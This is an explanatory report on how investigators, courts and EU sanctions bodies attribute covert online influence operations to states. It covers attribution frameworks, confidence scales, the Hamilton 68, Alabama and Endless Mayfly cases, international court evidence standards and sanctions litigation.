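Investigators also assess, on legal and ethical grounds, whether naming a culprit is proportionate and what it might lead to. This assessment can determine whether the public hears about a finding, but it has no bearing on who is guilty.

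Later work calls this the Information Influence Attribution Framework. Palmertz writes in *Attribution of Information Influence Operations* that it has informed the methods of Microsoft and the security company Recorded Future, and that the EU's diplomatic service drew on it for its own system for exposing foreign manipulation.

Pamment and Smith also complained that phrases such as "Kremlin-backed" leave it unclear what a government did. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts a scale that Jason Healey designed for cyberattacks. Its lowest stages cover states that try to stop an operation and states that ignore it. The higher stages divide the top step of the attribution ladder into smaller ones.

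| State involvement | What it could mean in the Harbour case |
|---|---|
| Encouraged | Officials endorse the campaign as a matter of policy, but others control it |
| Shaped | Officials informally suggest arguments to the firm |
| Coordinated | The ministry covertly gives the firm technical or tactical help |
| Ordered | The ministry has the firm run the campaign on its behalf |
| Rogue-conducted | Officials run the campaign without their government's approval |
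| Executed or integrated | The government runs the campaign directly, with its own staff and resources |

Smith and colleagues suggest that a state-shaped operation may merit a diplomatic protest, while a state-integrated one could justify sanctions or legal action. Investigators can often see from public posts that officials repeat a campaign's claims, but they usually need contracts, messages or payment records to tell whether the state helped the campaign or ordered it.

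### The test on Russian campaigns

Smith and colleagues tried out the framework on Russian campaigns about Ukraine, using mainly open sources. A NATO-accredited centre in Riga and the Ukrainian Centre for Strategic Communications ran the project jointly.

The strongest technical evidence came from an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, into websites that helped the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik evade the EU's 2022 ban. The group counted a site only if at least two technical indicators matched, such as an internet address and a Google Analytics tracking code. Sites that share a tracking code send their traffic data to the same account, which is hard to explain by chance.

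The evidence about fondfbr.ru, the source of a false story about Ukrainian children deported to Spain, was weaker. The site used a Russian registrar, hid its owner's name, shared an internet address with about 1,700 other sites and had free security certificates. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that harmless sites can have all these features, but argue that together they raise confidence. The features do so only if they are more common among propaganda sites than among ordinary ones. Free certificates are common on both, so they add almost nothing. The site's public association with Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Wagner, is much more informative.

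The fullest test examined claims of corruption in Ukraine. Analysts collected more than 130,000 messages from July to December 2023 and identified 86 "information incidents", each with at least six messages on a shared theme. In a subset of 50 incidents, several Telegram channels reposted the same content within one to three minutes. Many of the posts came from a single channel, and channels posing as local Ukrainian media forwarded them. In one incident, 11 accounts left 19 nearly identical comments on Ukrainian news pages. The comments matched templates from a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia.

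Smith and colleagues concluded with high confidence that the operation was "state-shaped to state-coordinated" by Russia. The evidence of coordination between channels is good, and the templates connect some of the comments to a pro-Russian group. But the analysts had no contracts or payment records, which are the kinds of evidence that would show whether the state had coordinated the work under the framework's own criteria.

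The contextual evidence is also partly circular. The analysts selected the incidents partly because they contained pro-Kremlin narratives, which made a resemblance to Russian state messaging almost inevitable, and then counted that resemblance as evidence of Russian involvement. They also noted that messages about corruption increased after President Zelensky visited the United States in December 2023. Russian operators might well have exploited the visit, but ordinary critics of Ukrainian corruption would also have had more to say that week.

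Smith and colleagues ruled out rogue officials because the campaign served Russia's interests and state media had promoted it. An official who acted without permission but agreed with the government's aims could have produced the same public evidence. The framework makes such gaps easier to find because it requires analysts to list what is missing, but they can still reach a firmer conclusion than the evidence supports.

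### What "high confidence" means

Analysts usually express their certainty as a confidence level. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) takes its definitions of these levels from American intelligence agencies. Low confidence generally means that the information is questionable, implausible or too fragmentary for a solid conclusion. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level. High confidence generally requires high-quality information or a question that allows a solid judgement, but a high-confidence judgement "still carries a risk of being wrong".

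These definitions describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability that a conclusion is true. For example, someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can be highly confident that it has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads.

Other scales attach numbers to the words, which can create new confusion. In a table comparing several scales, Smith and colleagues list "high confidence" in Microsoft's model as 60–79 out of 100 and "very high confidence" as 80 or more. Yet they describe their own verdict on the corruption campaign as "high" and put it at 80 per cent or more. If readers treat these scores as probabilities, a "high confidence" finding could have up to a 40 per cent chance of being wrong under Microsoft's model, but at most 20 per cent under theirs.

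Neither number is a measured error rate. To measure one, researchers would have to collect findings that analysts had made with high confidence, learn the true culprit in each case, and count how many findings were wrong. Microsoft's paper reports no such check. Smith and colleagues' test could not provide one either, because they had no independent record of who was behind the corruption campaign.

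Even a careful study would have trouble establishing who ran each operation, because confessions, leaks and trials settle only some cases, and the operators they expose may be more careless than the rest. It would be easier to measure how often analysts agree, by giving several teams the same case file without showing them each other's conclusions. Agreement would not prove the teams right, since the same false flag could fool them all, but frequent disagreement would show that a confidence level depended heavily on who investigated.

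Companies also use confidence levels inconsistently. In its first report of 2026, Meta attributed 52 Facebook accounts, 134 Pages and 35 Instagram accounts "with high confidence" to Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator that has worked on government-related contracts. In the same report, it attributed a domestic Pakistani network to the military's public relations wing without giving a confidence level. A reader cannot tell whether Meta was more certain about Ruposters or just worded the two cases differently.

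Carnegie Endowment's *Influence Operations Researchers Want Guidance on Best Practice* (2022) reported that investigators had long worried about the lack of widely agreed best practices.

### When a second report adds nothing

Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival state ran the Harbour network. The odds are then 1 to 9. The platform publishes a report blaming the state. If the platform would blame the state in 90 per cent of cases where it was responsible and in 10 per cent of cases where it was not, the report is nine times likelier if the state is responsible. The investigator can then update the odds with a simple rule:

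new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the report is if the accused is responsible.

Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by nine gives 9 to 9, or a 50 per cent chance that the state is responsible. An AI company then publishes an equally reliable report, based on its own evidence. Multiplying by nine again gives 81 to 9, or 90 per cent.

But if the AI company had only repeated the platform's conclusion, it would have published the same report whether or not the state was guilty. The investigator should then multiply the odds by one, which leaves the probability at 50 per cent. Ten newspapers quoting the platform would not change it either.

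Most real cases fall in between. If the AI company started from the platform's conclusion but found some evidence of its own, its report might be three times as likely if the state were responsible as if it were not. The odds would then be 27 to 9, a probability of 75 per cent.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If the investigator had started at 1 to 99, because many other governments and companies had reasons to oppose the base, two independent reports would raise the probability only to 45 per cent. A motive can justify higher starting odds, but the investigator must not count the motive again as contextual evidence.

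Published attributions often depend on each other. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations and found that 19 made their own attribution, while 36 relied on someone else's, with 26 citing it and ten adding evidence to it. Platforms gave a few research groups advance notice of takedowns and usually suggested evidence for them to examine. The researchers could check public posts, but not the technical records behind the platforms' conclusions.

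Companies can add to the evidence by exchanging leads. Meta passed OpenAI its findings about a Russian network that targeted Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. According to Meta, OpenAI then conducted an "independent investigation", identified activity from the same network and removed it. In the case of the fake Burke Institute, OpenAI passed the lead to Meta.

A second company's agreement is stronger evidence if that company would have noticed an error by the first. For example, if OpenAI finds prompts in which operators discuss their Russian manager, it has evidence that Meta lacked. Finding only that someone used ChatGPT to write posts on the Pages Meta had identified would confirm a link between the accounts but give little evidence of which country was behind them. A company could help readers judge this by listing which facts it received and which it found itself.

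### Hamilton 68

In 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of an American think tank called the German Marshall Fund, launched Hamilton 68, a public dashboard that showed which topics a fixed list of Twitter accounts was promoting. Journalists used it to report on what Russian bots were supposedly posting about.

The German Marshall Fund's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* gave a more complicated description, saying that the dashboard followed 600 accounts "linked to Russian influence efforts" but that Russia did not directly control all of them. The accounts came from three networks: openly pro-Russian users, users who had tweeted as part of a disinformation campaign linked to Russian media, and automated accounts. The first group, at least, could include people simply expressing their own opinions.

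The dashboard made this easy to miss. Racket News' *Hamilton 68* reports that the dashboard's original page described one section as "Content Tweeted by Bots and Trolls". An ordinary user who had shared certain articles could therefore appear under that heading.

The Alliance never published the list, so outsiders could not check who was on it, but Twitter obtained a copy. According to the Daily Dot, Twitter found that only 36 of the 644 accounts were registered in Russia, and the users reportedly included a constitutional scholar. Yoel Roth, then a senior Twitter official, wanted to challenge the dashboard publicly, but the findings became widely known only in 2023, when the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal emails.

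Russian operators often register accounts abroad, so the figure of 36 does not prove that the other 608 users were genuine. But the Alliance had selected the accounts for what they shared and whom they interacted with. It would have needed evidence about who ran them before anyone could fairly call them Russian.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard 2017 2018* blames others for misrepresenting the data. It notes that the Alliance had published clarifications that some accounts belonged to real users and many were not in Russia. This is a reasonable defence of the written method but a weaker one of the dashboard's label. The method supported a claim about a collection of accounts that spread similar material, but many readers took it as a claim about who was behind each account.

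### Russian followers in Alabama

Hamilton 68's labels misled readers, but in Alabama's 2017 special election for the US Senate, someone appears to have planted evidence of Russian support for Roy Moore, the Republican candidate. Thousands of Twitter accounts that looked Russian began following him, and news outlets reported on these new followers.

In December 2018 The New York Times described an internal document from a secret project by Democratic technology experts to help Moore's opponent, Doug Jones. The document claimed that the project had run a "false flag" operation to make it look as if a Russian botnet was promoting Moore. A participant said he did not recognise that claim, and the document may have exaggerated what the project did. Jones won narrowly, but nobody showed that the followers had affected the result.

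The deception relied on very weak evidence. Anyone can give an account a Russian name, and Moore had no control over who followed him. Twitter could have checked where the users logged in and how they had created the accounts, but the public saw only names, profiles and a sudden increase in followers. A document from inside the project exposed the apparent false flag.

The timing probably helped too, because many Americans were looking for Russian interference after the 2016 election. Palmertz warns that confirmation bias is particularly acute when analysts expect interference. He also describes "overattribution", or drawing strong conclusions from weak or ambiguous signals. Both could lead an honest investigator to blame the actor an impostor is imitating.

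### Endless Mayfly

Investigators can also be too slow to connect operations. The Endless Mayfly case began in April 2017, when Reddit users noticed a fake news article on indepnedent.co, a misspelling of the British newspaper The Independent's web address. Over the next 22 months, Citizen Lab connected the article to a network of 135 fake articles, 72 domains and 11 invented personas.

The evidence pointed to Iran. The articles served Iranian interests, and of the ten sites that most often referred to them, eight shared an internet address or registration details. A site called IUVM Press referred to them 57 times and hosted a document stating that its parent organisation was headquartered in Tehran. But Citizen Lab could not rule out a false flag or a sympathetic third party, so in 2019 it concluded with only moderate confidence that the operation was "Iran-aligned" (Lim, *Attributing Endless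 Mayfly*).

In December 2025, Meta went further and attributed the operation to the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), which the United States had sanctioned as owned or controlled by Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It also concluded that a series of networks that investigators had been tracking separately, from the first Iranian network it took down in 2018 to websites aimed at the 2024 US election, belonged to the same operation. Meta's earlier attribution to Iran had identified the right country but did not name an organisation.

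The operators' attempt to hide helped Meta make the connection. In early 2024 they moved many of their websites at once from long-used internet addresses to new ones, which revealed that the sites belonged together. The newer sites also shared analytics tags, plugins and an unusual page-footer format. A search for other sites with the same pattern led to an Iranian web designer who had operated a core part of the network Meta removed in 2018.

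This is much stronger evidence than a shared political opinion. Meta said the pattern was exceedingly rare and that its own investigations and public sources provided other evidence. But Meta did not publish enough for outsiders to rule out the possibility that a designer had reused the work for another client.

Palmertz calls the failure to connect related incidents "linkage blindness". In this case, the failure seems to have been partly due to timing, because some of the best evidence appeared only when the operators moved their sites in 2024. A sanctions body deciding in 2019 would have had good reason to suspect Iran, but a weaker case against IUVM.

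The case also shows how one attribution can become evidence for another. After FireEye's 2018 tip, Facebook removed accounts connected to some of the same websites. Citizen Lab then cited FireEye, Facebook and Twitter as corroboration. FireEye did add evidence, because it had found phone numbers and registration details that Citizen Lab lacked. But counting FireEye and Facebook as fully independent would have overstated the evidence. If the public sources that Meta used in 2025 included Citizen Lab's report, part of Meta's own earlier finding would have come back to it as confirmation.

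### Which mistakes AI makes likelier

The apparent false flag in Alabama did not require generative AI. But a more convincing imitation of a Russian operation would once have required a writer who knew the mistakes Russian speakers make in English and the arguments Russian networks favour. An operator can now give a language model examples of a network's posts and ask for hundreds more in the same style.

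Suppose investigators have found a typical Russian mistranslation in 45 per cent of Russian operations and 5 per cent of others. The mistake is then nine times more likely to appear if the culprit is Russian, so finding it would raise the probability of a Russian culprit from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. If impostors use AI to copy the mistake until it appears in 20 per cent of other operations, finding it raises that probability only to 20 per cent. Russian operators can also use AI to correct their own mistakes. If the mistake then appears in only 20 per cent of their operations, it is equally common in both groups and no longer helps identify the culprit.

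Investigators who keep using the old figures will blame Russia for some imitations and miss Russian operators who write flawless English.

AI could also make writing style a less reliable way to connect campaigns. Two unrelated groups may sound alike because they use the same chatbot, and one group can use AI to give each of its fake brands a different style.

AI is much less useful for faking the payment cards, phone numbers and devices in a company's records than for imitating a writing style. An impostor can still forge technical traces, as the hackers behind Olympic Destroyer did, but this takes access or technical skill that imitating a style does not, and the false traces must be consistent with each other.

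People also make attribution mistakes without AI. For example, people chose the misleading label on Hamilton 68, and readers can count one company's finding twice.

These mistakes are most dangerous when they combine. Suppose the fishing company that would lose its berths hires a firm to oppose the Harbour base, and the firm has a language model imitate the rival state's known propaganda. A newspaper, a university team and an allied government might all read the posts, recognise the style and blame the rival state. All three would have relied on the same forged clue, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked. The platform's payment records might be the first evidence that did not come from the language model.

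## What courts and sanctions bodies accept as proof

Investigators might use payment records to trace the Harbour accounts to the marketing firm, and the firm's files to trace the campaign to the rival state's defence ministry. They would then have to persuade a court or sanctions body to act. A criminal jury would want to know what one freelancer did and knew. A sanctions committee would ask whether the firm took part in a state's campaign. An international court would ask whether the state is legally responsible for that campaign.

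### When a contractor's acts count as a state's

States act through people, so international law has rules for deciding whose acts count as a state's own. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out these rules in 2001 in its articles on state responsibility. Courts and governments generally treat the rules on attribution as binding custom, although the articles are not a treaty.

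Article 4 covers a state's organs, such as its ministries, police forces and intelligence services. If GRU officers write the posts, the posts are Russia's own acts. Under Article 7, this holds even if the officers exceeded their orders, as long as they acted in an official capacity. A government could therefore be responsible for what Smith and colleagues call a rogue-conducted operation.

Article 5 adds private bodies that the law authorises to use governmental powers, such as a company that runs a prison. Writing propaganda under a public relations contract probably doesn't count as using governmental power.

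Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, endorsed the occupation and decided it should continue. The International Court of Justice treated the occupation as Iran's act from then on. Praise alone is not enough, so the medal Russia gave John Mark Dougan does not make his fake news sites acts of the Russian state.

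Most contractors fall under Article 8, which attributes their acts to a state if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. The Court defined control narrowly in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force, and had helped choose their targets. The judges still did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because nobody had proved that it had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed them. But they did hold it responsible for mines that people in its pay had laid in Nicaraguan waters on its instructions.

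*Bosnian Genocide* (2007) confirmed how demanding this test is. Serbia had supported the Bosnian Serb army and paid some of its officers' salaries. The judges found no proof that Serbia had ordered or controlled the massacre at Srebrenica, so they did not attribute the genocide to Serbia, although they held that Serbia had failed to prevent it. They required proof that the state had given instructions or exercised control for each operation, not just for the group's activities in general. They also rejected the looser "overall control" test used by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, under which financing an armed group and helping to plan its activities could be enough.

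The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a company, so Article 8 is the obvious basis for holding Russia responsible for its actions. According to The Brussels Times, the EU says that Russia's presidential administration funds, directs and supervises the agency's projects. Under the Court's test, funding and general supervision would not be enough. If an official approved the plan for Doppelgänger's copies of European news sites, that campaign would probably count as Russia's act. The SDA's smaller campaigns would need separate evidence.

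Instructions can be easier to prove than control. If the ministry in the Harbour case told the firm to invent 200 residents, investigators would not have to show that anyone at the ministry supervised the daily posting. If it asked only for "public support" and the firm thought of the fake residents itself, the case would be harder to prove. The Commission's commentary suggests asking whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. A ministry that had already bought fake residents from the same firm would struggle to argue that they went beyond the mission.

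Officials' own acts do not raise these difficulties. When someone in Russia's presidential administration plans or pays for a campaign, Article 4 attributes that act to Russia, whatever the contractor does next. But Russia is responsible only if the act also breaks a rule. Existing law prohibits only coercive intervention, and a campaign of fake comments may not be coercive.

### What the International Court of Justice has counted as proof

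The International Court of Justice has never decided a case about an online influence operation. It can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and Russia, China and the United States have not done so for disputes in general. Its decisions about naval mines, missile attacks and massacres are still the best guide to how international judges would treat the evidence.

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the judges relied on circumstantial evidence. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors had died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. But Albania watched the channel closely, and experts found that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines there. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

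They accepted that a victim often cannot get direct proof from inside another state's territory, and so may rely more freely on inference. The inference must leave no room for reasonable doubt, and it carries most weight when a series of linked facts leads to a single conclusion. In the Harbour case, activity during working hours in the rival state's time zone and arguments that suit its defence ministry would be consistent with the ministry being responsible, but also with the fishing company that stands to lose its berths being responsible. An invoice addressed to the ministry would rule out most other explanations.

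*Corfu Channel* also offers a way around attribution, because the court held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about the mines, regardless of who laid them. The Harbour country could argue that the rival state knew what the marketing firm was doing and let it continue. It would have to prove that knowledge, since the judges said that control of territory does not establish it. A government has less reason to notice a firm's fake accounts than to notice a minelayer off its coast. The duty to stop such activity also covers only acts that violate another state's rights, so the two states would still dispute whether the operation was coercive.

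In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States failed to prove that it had acted in self-defence when it attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. It said it was responding to a missile that hit a US-flagged tanker and a mine that damaged an American warship. American forces had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. The judges called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Iran and Iraq were at war and both were laying mines, so proof that Iran had laid others did not show that it had laid the one that damaged the warship. Iran still lost its claim for compensation, on other grounds.

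Much evidence about influence operations has the same weakness as the matching serial numbers in *Oil Platforms*. Imitators can copy a phrase, template or website design that Russian operators have used before, and can do so more easily than they could obtain an Iranian mine. The Court also discounted press reports in that case. It had already warned in *Nicaragua* that many reports may come from one source and would then carry no more weight than that source.

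The International Court of Justice has not set one standard of proof for every case, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in *Oil Platforms* that it did not explain which standard it was using. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity and used the same standard to decide whether Serbia was responsible for the killings. For Serbia's failure to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. A covert campaign against a naval base is much less serious than genocide, so the Court would probably accept somewhat less than fully conclusive proof, but nobody knows how much less.

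In *Armed Activities* (2005), a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice preferred evidence from the time of the events and from people with direct knowledge, and treated material prepared for the case with caution. The court has also given particular weight to statements that officials make against their own government's interest. If an accusing government could prove that internal plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm, and notes of its meetings with officials were genuine, they would therefore be more persuasive than a dossier the government wrote for the judges.

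A court might accept the documents even though somebody stole them. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain gathered some of its evidence by sweeping the minefield without Albania's permission. The judges held that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty but still relied on the mines Britain had found.

Courts may not get evidence that a government keeps secret. Serbia blacked out parts of its defence council's minutes in Bosnia's genocide case against it, and the judges declined to order it to produce full copies. Critics thought the missing passages might have shown what its government knew or ordered. A government accused of running an influence operation could similarly refuse to hand over its contracts with a propaganda firm.

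### Acting on evidence that stays secret

Governments often act without going to court. Before taking countermeasures, a state must normally call on the responsible state to stop, give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate, although it can act sooner if it urgently needs to protect its rights. The International Law Commission's articles do not require the state taking countermeasures to publish its evidence.

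The British Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that states have no legal obligation to disclose the information behind an attribution. The United States, France and Germany have taken similar positions. Britain also denies that a state must always give notice before responding to a covert cyber operation, since doing so might reveal the state's capabilities. Russia and China, which are often accused, have pressed for accusers to produce evidence. This demand serves their interests, but it is also reasonable, because a state that receives no evidence cannot explain an apparent link or show that someone has framed it.

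The rule on mistakes is stricter. Under the Commission's commentary, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If the Harbour country suspended a fisheries treaty with the rival state and the client turned out to be the fishing company, good faith would not excuse the suspension.

The state also has to be right about the law. Suppose its analysts are 90 per cent sure who ordered the posts, and its lawyers are 60 per cent sure that a court would find the posts unlawful. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that countermeasures would be lawful is 54 per cent (0.9 × 0.6). Better intelligence could raise that to 60 per cent at most.

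A wrongly accused state can retaliate, even if the legal risk to its accuser seems remote because the state may have no court to complain to.

### How EU judges review sanctions

People on an EU sanctions list can ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the decision to list them, and either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

The leading case is *Commission v. Kadi*, often called Kadi II. The EU had frozen the funds of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after the UN listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that most of the reasons for listing him were detailed enough for him to answer. But when he denied the allegations, the EU authorities produced no information or evidence to support them, so he won.

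Under Kadi II, a sanctions listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis". The judges check the facts, not just whether the reasons sound plausible, and the authority has the burden of proof. The listing can stand on a single reason if that reason holds up and is enough to justify it. The authority can ask the judges to read secret evidence without showing all of it to the applicant, but if it also withholds evidence from the judges, they must decide without it.

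The EU's approach is less demanding than that of the International Court of Justice. EU judges weigh all the evidence together, and may accept press articles if several sources give specific and consistent accounts. In the SDA's case, the Council of the EU, made up of member states' ministers, could use Meta's findings, the documents released in the United States and the leaked files. It would not have to show that the Kremlin had effective control of each campaign.

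In September 2026 the judges considered whether authorities could infer state control from Russia's political system. A Russian energy company indirectly owned 51 per cent of Inter Rao Lietuva, which imported electricity into Lithuania. Lithuania had put the importer on a national list in 2022 and frozen its funds, saying that President Putin, who was under EU sanctions, controlled it. The authorities argued that his power was so unlimited in practice that he could control any company operating in Russia.

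According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-147/25* (2026), that argument is not enough to prove control over a particular company. An authority needs direct evidence or a set of specific, precise and consistent indications. Informal control can count, but the authority has to prove it. Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice judgment on national lists of entities* (2026) adds that a "link" to a sanctioned person isn't enough either, but that Russia's autocratic system is still relevant context. The judges left the Lithuanian court to decide whether the evidence against Inter Rao Lietuva was sufficient.

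This ruling is compatible with an earlier one from May 2026, in which the same court said that control covers "all forms of power or influence exercised over assets", even where a sanctioned person has no legal link to them, according to Reuters' *EU can freeze Russian assets held by trusts, court rules* (2026). Control can take almost any form, but somebody has to prove that it exists in the case at hand.

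Both cases were about who controls money, but the reasoning would probably also apply to cases about who ordered propaganda, because many attributions rely on the same shortcut. An investigator who traces a network to Moscow might argue that nobody there could run it without the Kremlin's consent. After the September ruling, the Council would be unwise to base a listing on that argument alone.

The Council also has to be careful when it relies on other countries' investigations. It sanctioned the Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc in May 2023, partly because of criminal cases against him in Moldova. According to Blackstone Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, the General Court found it unclear whether the Council's grounds concerned only financial misconduct or also threats to Moldovan democracy. The court annulled the listing in October 2024 because the Council had not checked whether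 Moldova had respected Plahotniuc's rights in the criminal cases.

The Court of Justice upheld that ruling in November 2026, according to The Insider's *EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc* (2026). The Council had argued that the investigations were only one of several sources, and that the alleged bribery of a Moldovan president was interference in democracy and justified sanctions by itself. The judges replied that the Council still had to check that his procedural rights had been respected. The Council would presumably have to do the same if it sanctioned the owner of a troll farm on the basis of a foreign police inquiry. This rule would not apply to a Meta takedown report, which is not a criminal proceeding, but the Council would still need to show that the report was reliable.

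Plahotniuc's assets stayed frozen after his victory because the Council had adopted a new decision in April 2026. That decision added the allegation that he met Kremlin representatives to seek support for interfering in Moldova's 2025 election. This allegation may be easier to defend, since The Insider had found flight records showing that he travelled to Moscow on a passport in a false name.

Other people have also won in court and stayed on the list. The General Court annulled two decisions to keep sanctions on Oleg Tkach, a former Russian senator, but he remained under sanctions (Meduza, *EU court overturns 2024 and 2025 sanctions decisions against former Russian senator*, 2026). A successful challenge may therefore overturn past decisions without lifting the sanctions.

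Evidence can also go out of date. *EU court annulled Council's Pumpyanskiy decision on eve of Russia sanctions rollover* (Fleming-Jones, 2025) reports that the General Court annulled decisions against the businessman Dmitry Pumpyanskiy because they relied on executive positions he no longer held. If any of the 24 SDA employees whom the Council listed in November 2026 leave the agency, an old staff list might not justify keeping them under sanctions.

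American and British officials can act on less. An American official needs reason to believe that a person meets the criteria for sanctions, and a British minister needs reasonable grounds to suspect it. Courts in both countries generally defer to the government's judgement on foreign policy and can consider classified evidence that the person never sees.

### No ruling yet on a covert disinformation listing

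No EU court is known to have ruled on the merits of a listing for information manipulation under the 2024 sanctions regime. Xavier Moreau, a French commentator, challenged his listing, but the General Court dismissed the case because he had filed too late (Lester, 2026, *EU General Court finds Moreau's delisting application is out of time*), so it did not assess the evidence against him.

Rulings under other regimes are only partly relevant. In December 2024 the General Court upheld sanctions on the Moldovan politicians Ilan Shor and Marina Tauber, but the Council had listed them for organising violent demonstrations, according to Agence Europe's *General Court upholds EU sanctions against Ilan Mironovich Shor*. In 2017 the same court upheld sanctions on Dmitry Kiselyov, a Russian television presenter and head of a state news agency, for propaganda supporting Russia's actions in Ukraine.

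The most important precedent is RT France. *Freedom of information and the European Union's competences* (Mastroianni, 2026) describes how the Council suspended Russian-controlled channels in March 2022 for broadcasts it regarded as war propaganda. The General Court, where Mastroianni was a judge until 2025, dismissed RT France's challenge in July 2022. It found enough evidence that Russia controlled the channel and that the channel had actively supported the invasion of Ukraine, and it accepted the suspension as a proportionate limit on free expression.

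Kiselyov and RT France broadcast under their own names, so the judges could watch the broadcasts and look up who funded the channel without having to identify covert authors. A challenge by one of the SDA's caricaturists would be a better test of attribution, because the Council would have to connect the SDA to fake sites, the sites to Russia and the caricaturist to the SDA's work.

### The free-speech and due-process objections

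Critics of the 2024 regime argue that it lets the Council punish people for their opinions. Colneric and Miron (2025), in *Legal Opinion*, note that the regime does not define disinformation and that the Council widened the criteria in May 2025. The amended text no longer requires information manipulation to be "coordinated." Two members of the European Parliament who oppose the sanctions commissioned the opinion, but Colneric's views carry some weight because she is a former judge of the Court of Justice. The critics' *Open Letter on EU Sanctions and Fundamental Rights* quotes the opinion's conclusion that the EU has "crossed the Rubicon" by restricting expression in ways that violate European and international law.

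Removing "coordinated" means the Council no longer has to show coordination, the part of an influence operation that platforms are best at proving. The Council can therefore rely more heavily on what a person said.

In December 2025, the Council listed Jacques Baud, a former Swiss army colonel, without alleging in its published reasons that Russia had paid him, instructed him or been in contact with him. The Council described him as a regular guest on pro-Russian programmes and a mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda, and gave the example that he had accused Ukraine of orchestrating its own invasion in order to join NATO.

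The legal criteria cover people who support actions attributable to the Russian government, so the dispute is largely about the word "support". If support includes independently repeating Russia's arguments, the Council needs to attribute only the wider campaign to Russia, and Baud's public statements are enough. If it requires cooperation with the campaign, the published reasons are insufficient. The broader reading would also cover people who are mistaken or stubborn but sincere, and it has little to do with covert operations. The Council's April 2026 listing of Euromore, a media platform, raises a similar question. EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats* describes Euromore as an "unofficial media relay" that amplifies Russian narratives, which might mean an arrangement with Moscow or only a shared outlook.

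Sanctions can have severe consequences for a person. WSWS (2025), a socialist news site that opposes the sanctions, reports that Hüseyin Doğru, a journalist in Germany, could draw only a minimal subsistence allowance from his bank account. It also reports that the German authorities had frozen his pregnant wife's account, although she was not on the sanctions list. When a newspaper asked about hiring him, Germany's economics ministry said this would be a criminal offence. Colneric and Miron acknowledge that the rules allow payments for food, rent, medicine and lawyers. In a Euronews opinion article, *EU sanctions* (2026), the German lawyer Joachim Steinhöfel argues that the measures violate human dignity and Germany's constitution.

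Outsiders have trouble judging these cases because the Council withholds its evidence packs from the public. It refused a request from the Swiss broadcaster RTS for the pack on Baud, saying that publication would expose personal data and the working methods of EU bodies, and would weaken the EU's international position (Council of the European Union, *Public access to documents*, 2026). RTS answered that the pack should consist partly of Baud's public statements, and that the Council could black out names.

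The Council has a stronger case for keeping intelligence secret than for keeping television interviews secret. But its refusal to disclose evidence applied to the press, and people on the list can receive the evidence against them. Doğru published his evidence pack after the Council rejected his lawyers' request to lift the sanctions. The General Court can also examine the evidence if the person sues before the deadline. The Council's best answer on free speech is the RT France judgment, which allows the EU to restrict war propaganda. It is less clear that the judgment would justify freezing an individual's bank account over interviews that nobody has shown Russia arranged.

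### Concord: when proof would have exposed its sources

A criminal trial gives the accused the best chance to test the evidence, which can deter governments that rely on secret sources from prosecuting. In February 2018 American prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three companies over the Internet Research Agency's campaign around the 2016 election. They alleged that Concord Management and Consulting, a company owned by Yevgeny Prigozhin, had funded the campaign, whose monthly budget exceeded $1.25 million by September 2016.

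The prosecutors probably did not expect a Russian defendant to appear. But Concord risked little by appearing, because it had no presence in the United States. It hired American lawyers and pleaded not guilty, which entitled it to see much of the evidence. In January 2019 the prosecutors told the court that someone had tried to discredit the investigation by putting altered copies of non-public case files online.

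The prosecutors charged a conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the agencies that regulate foreign political activity, so they did not have to prove that Russia was behind the campaign. In 2019, Judge Dabney Friedrich noted that the indictment described only private conduct by private actors, and criticised the government for public statements that linked the defendants to the Russian state. The case never reached a jury, even though the prosecutors could skip the difficult step of proving Russia's role.

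In March 2020, about three weeks before the trial, the prosecutors asked the judge to dismiss the charges against Concord and its sister company. They said a decision about classified information had limited the evidence they could use. They also said Concord was using the case to learn about American investigative methods while ignoring court orders that didn't suit it, and that it faced no realistic prospect of punishment. The judge dismissed the charges permanently. The charges against the Internet Research Agency and the 13 individuals remained, but none of these defendants had come to court.

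The dismissal did not mean that Concord was innocent. Prigozhin said in 2023 that he had founded and managed the Internet Research Agency. The dismissal also did not affect the sanctions that the US Treasury had imposed on Concord in March 2018 over the same campaign. The Treasury could keep them without showing its evidence to a jury or to Concord's lawyers.

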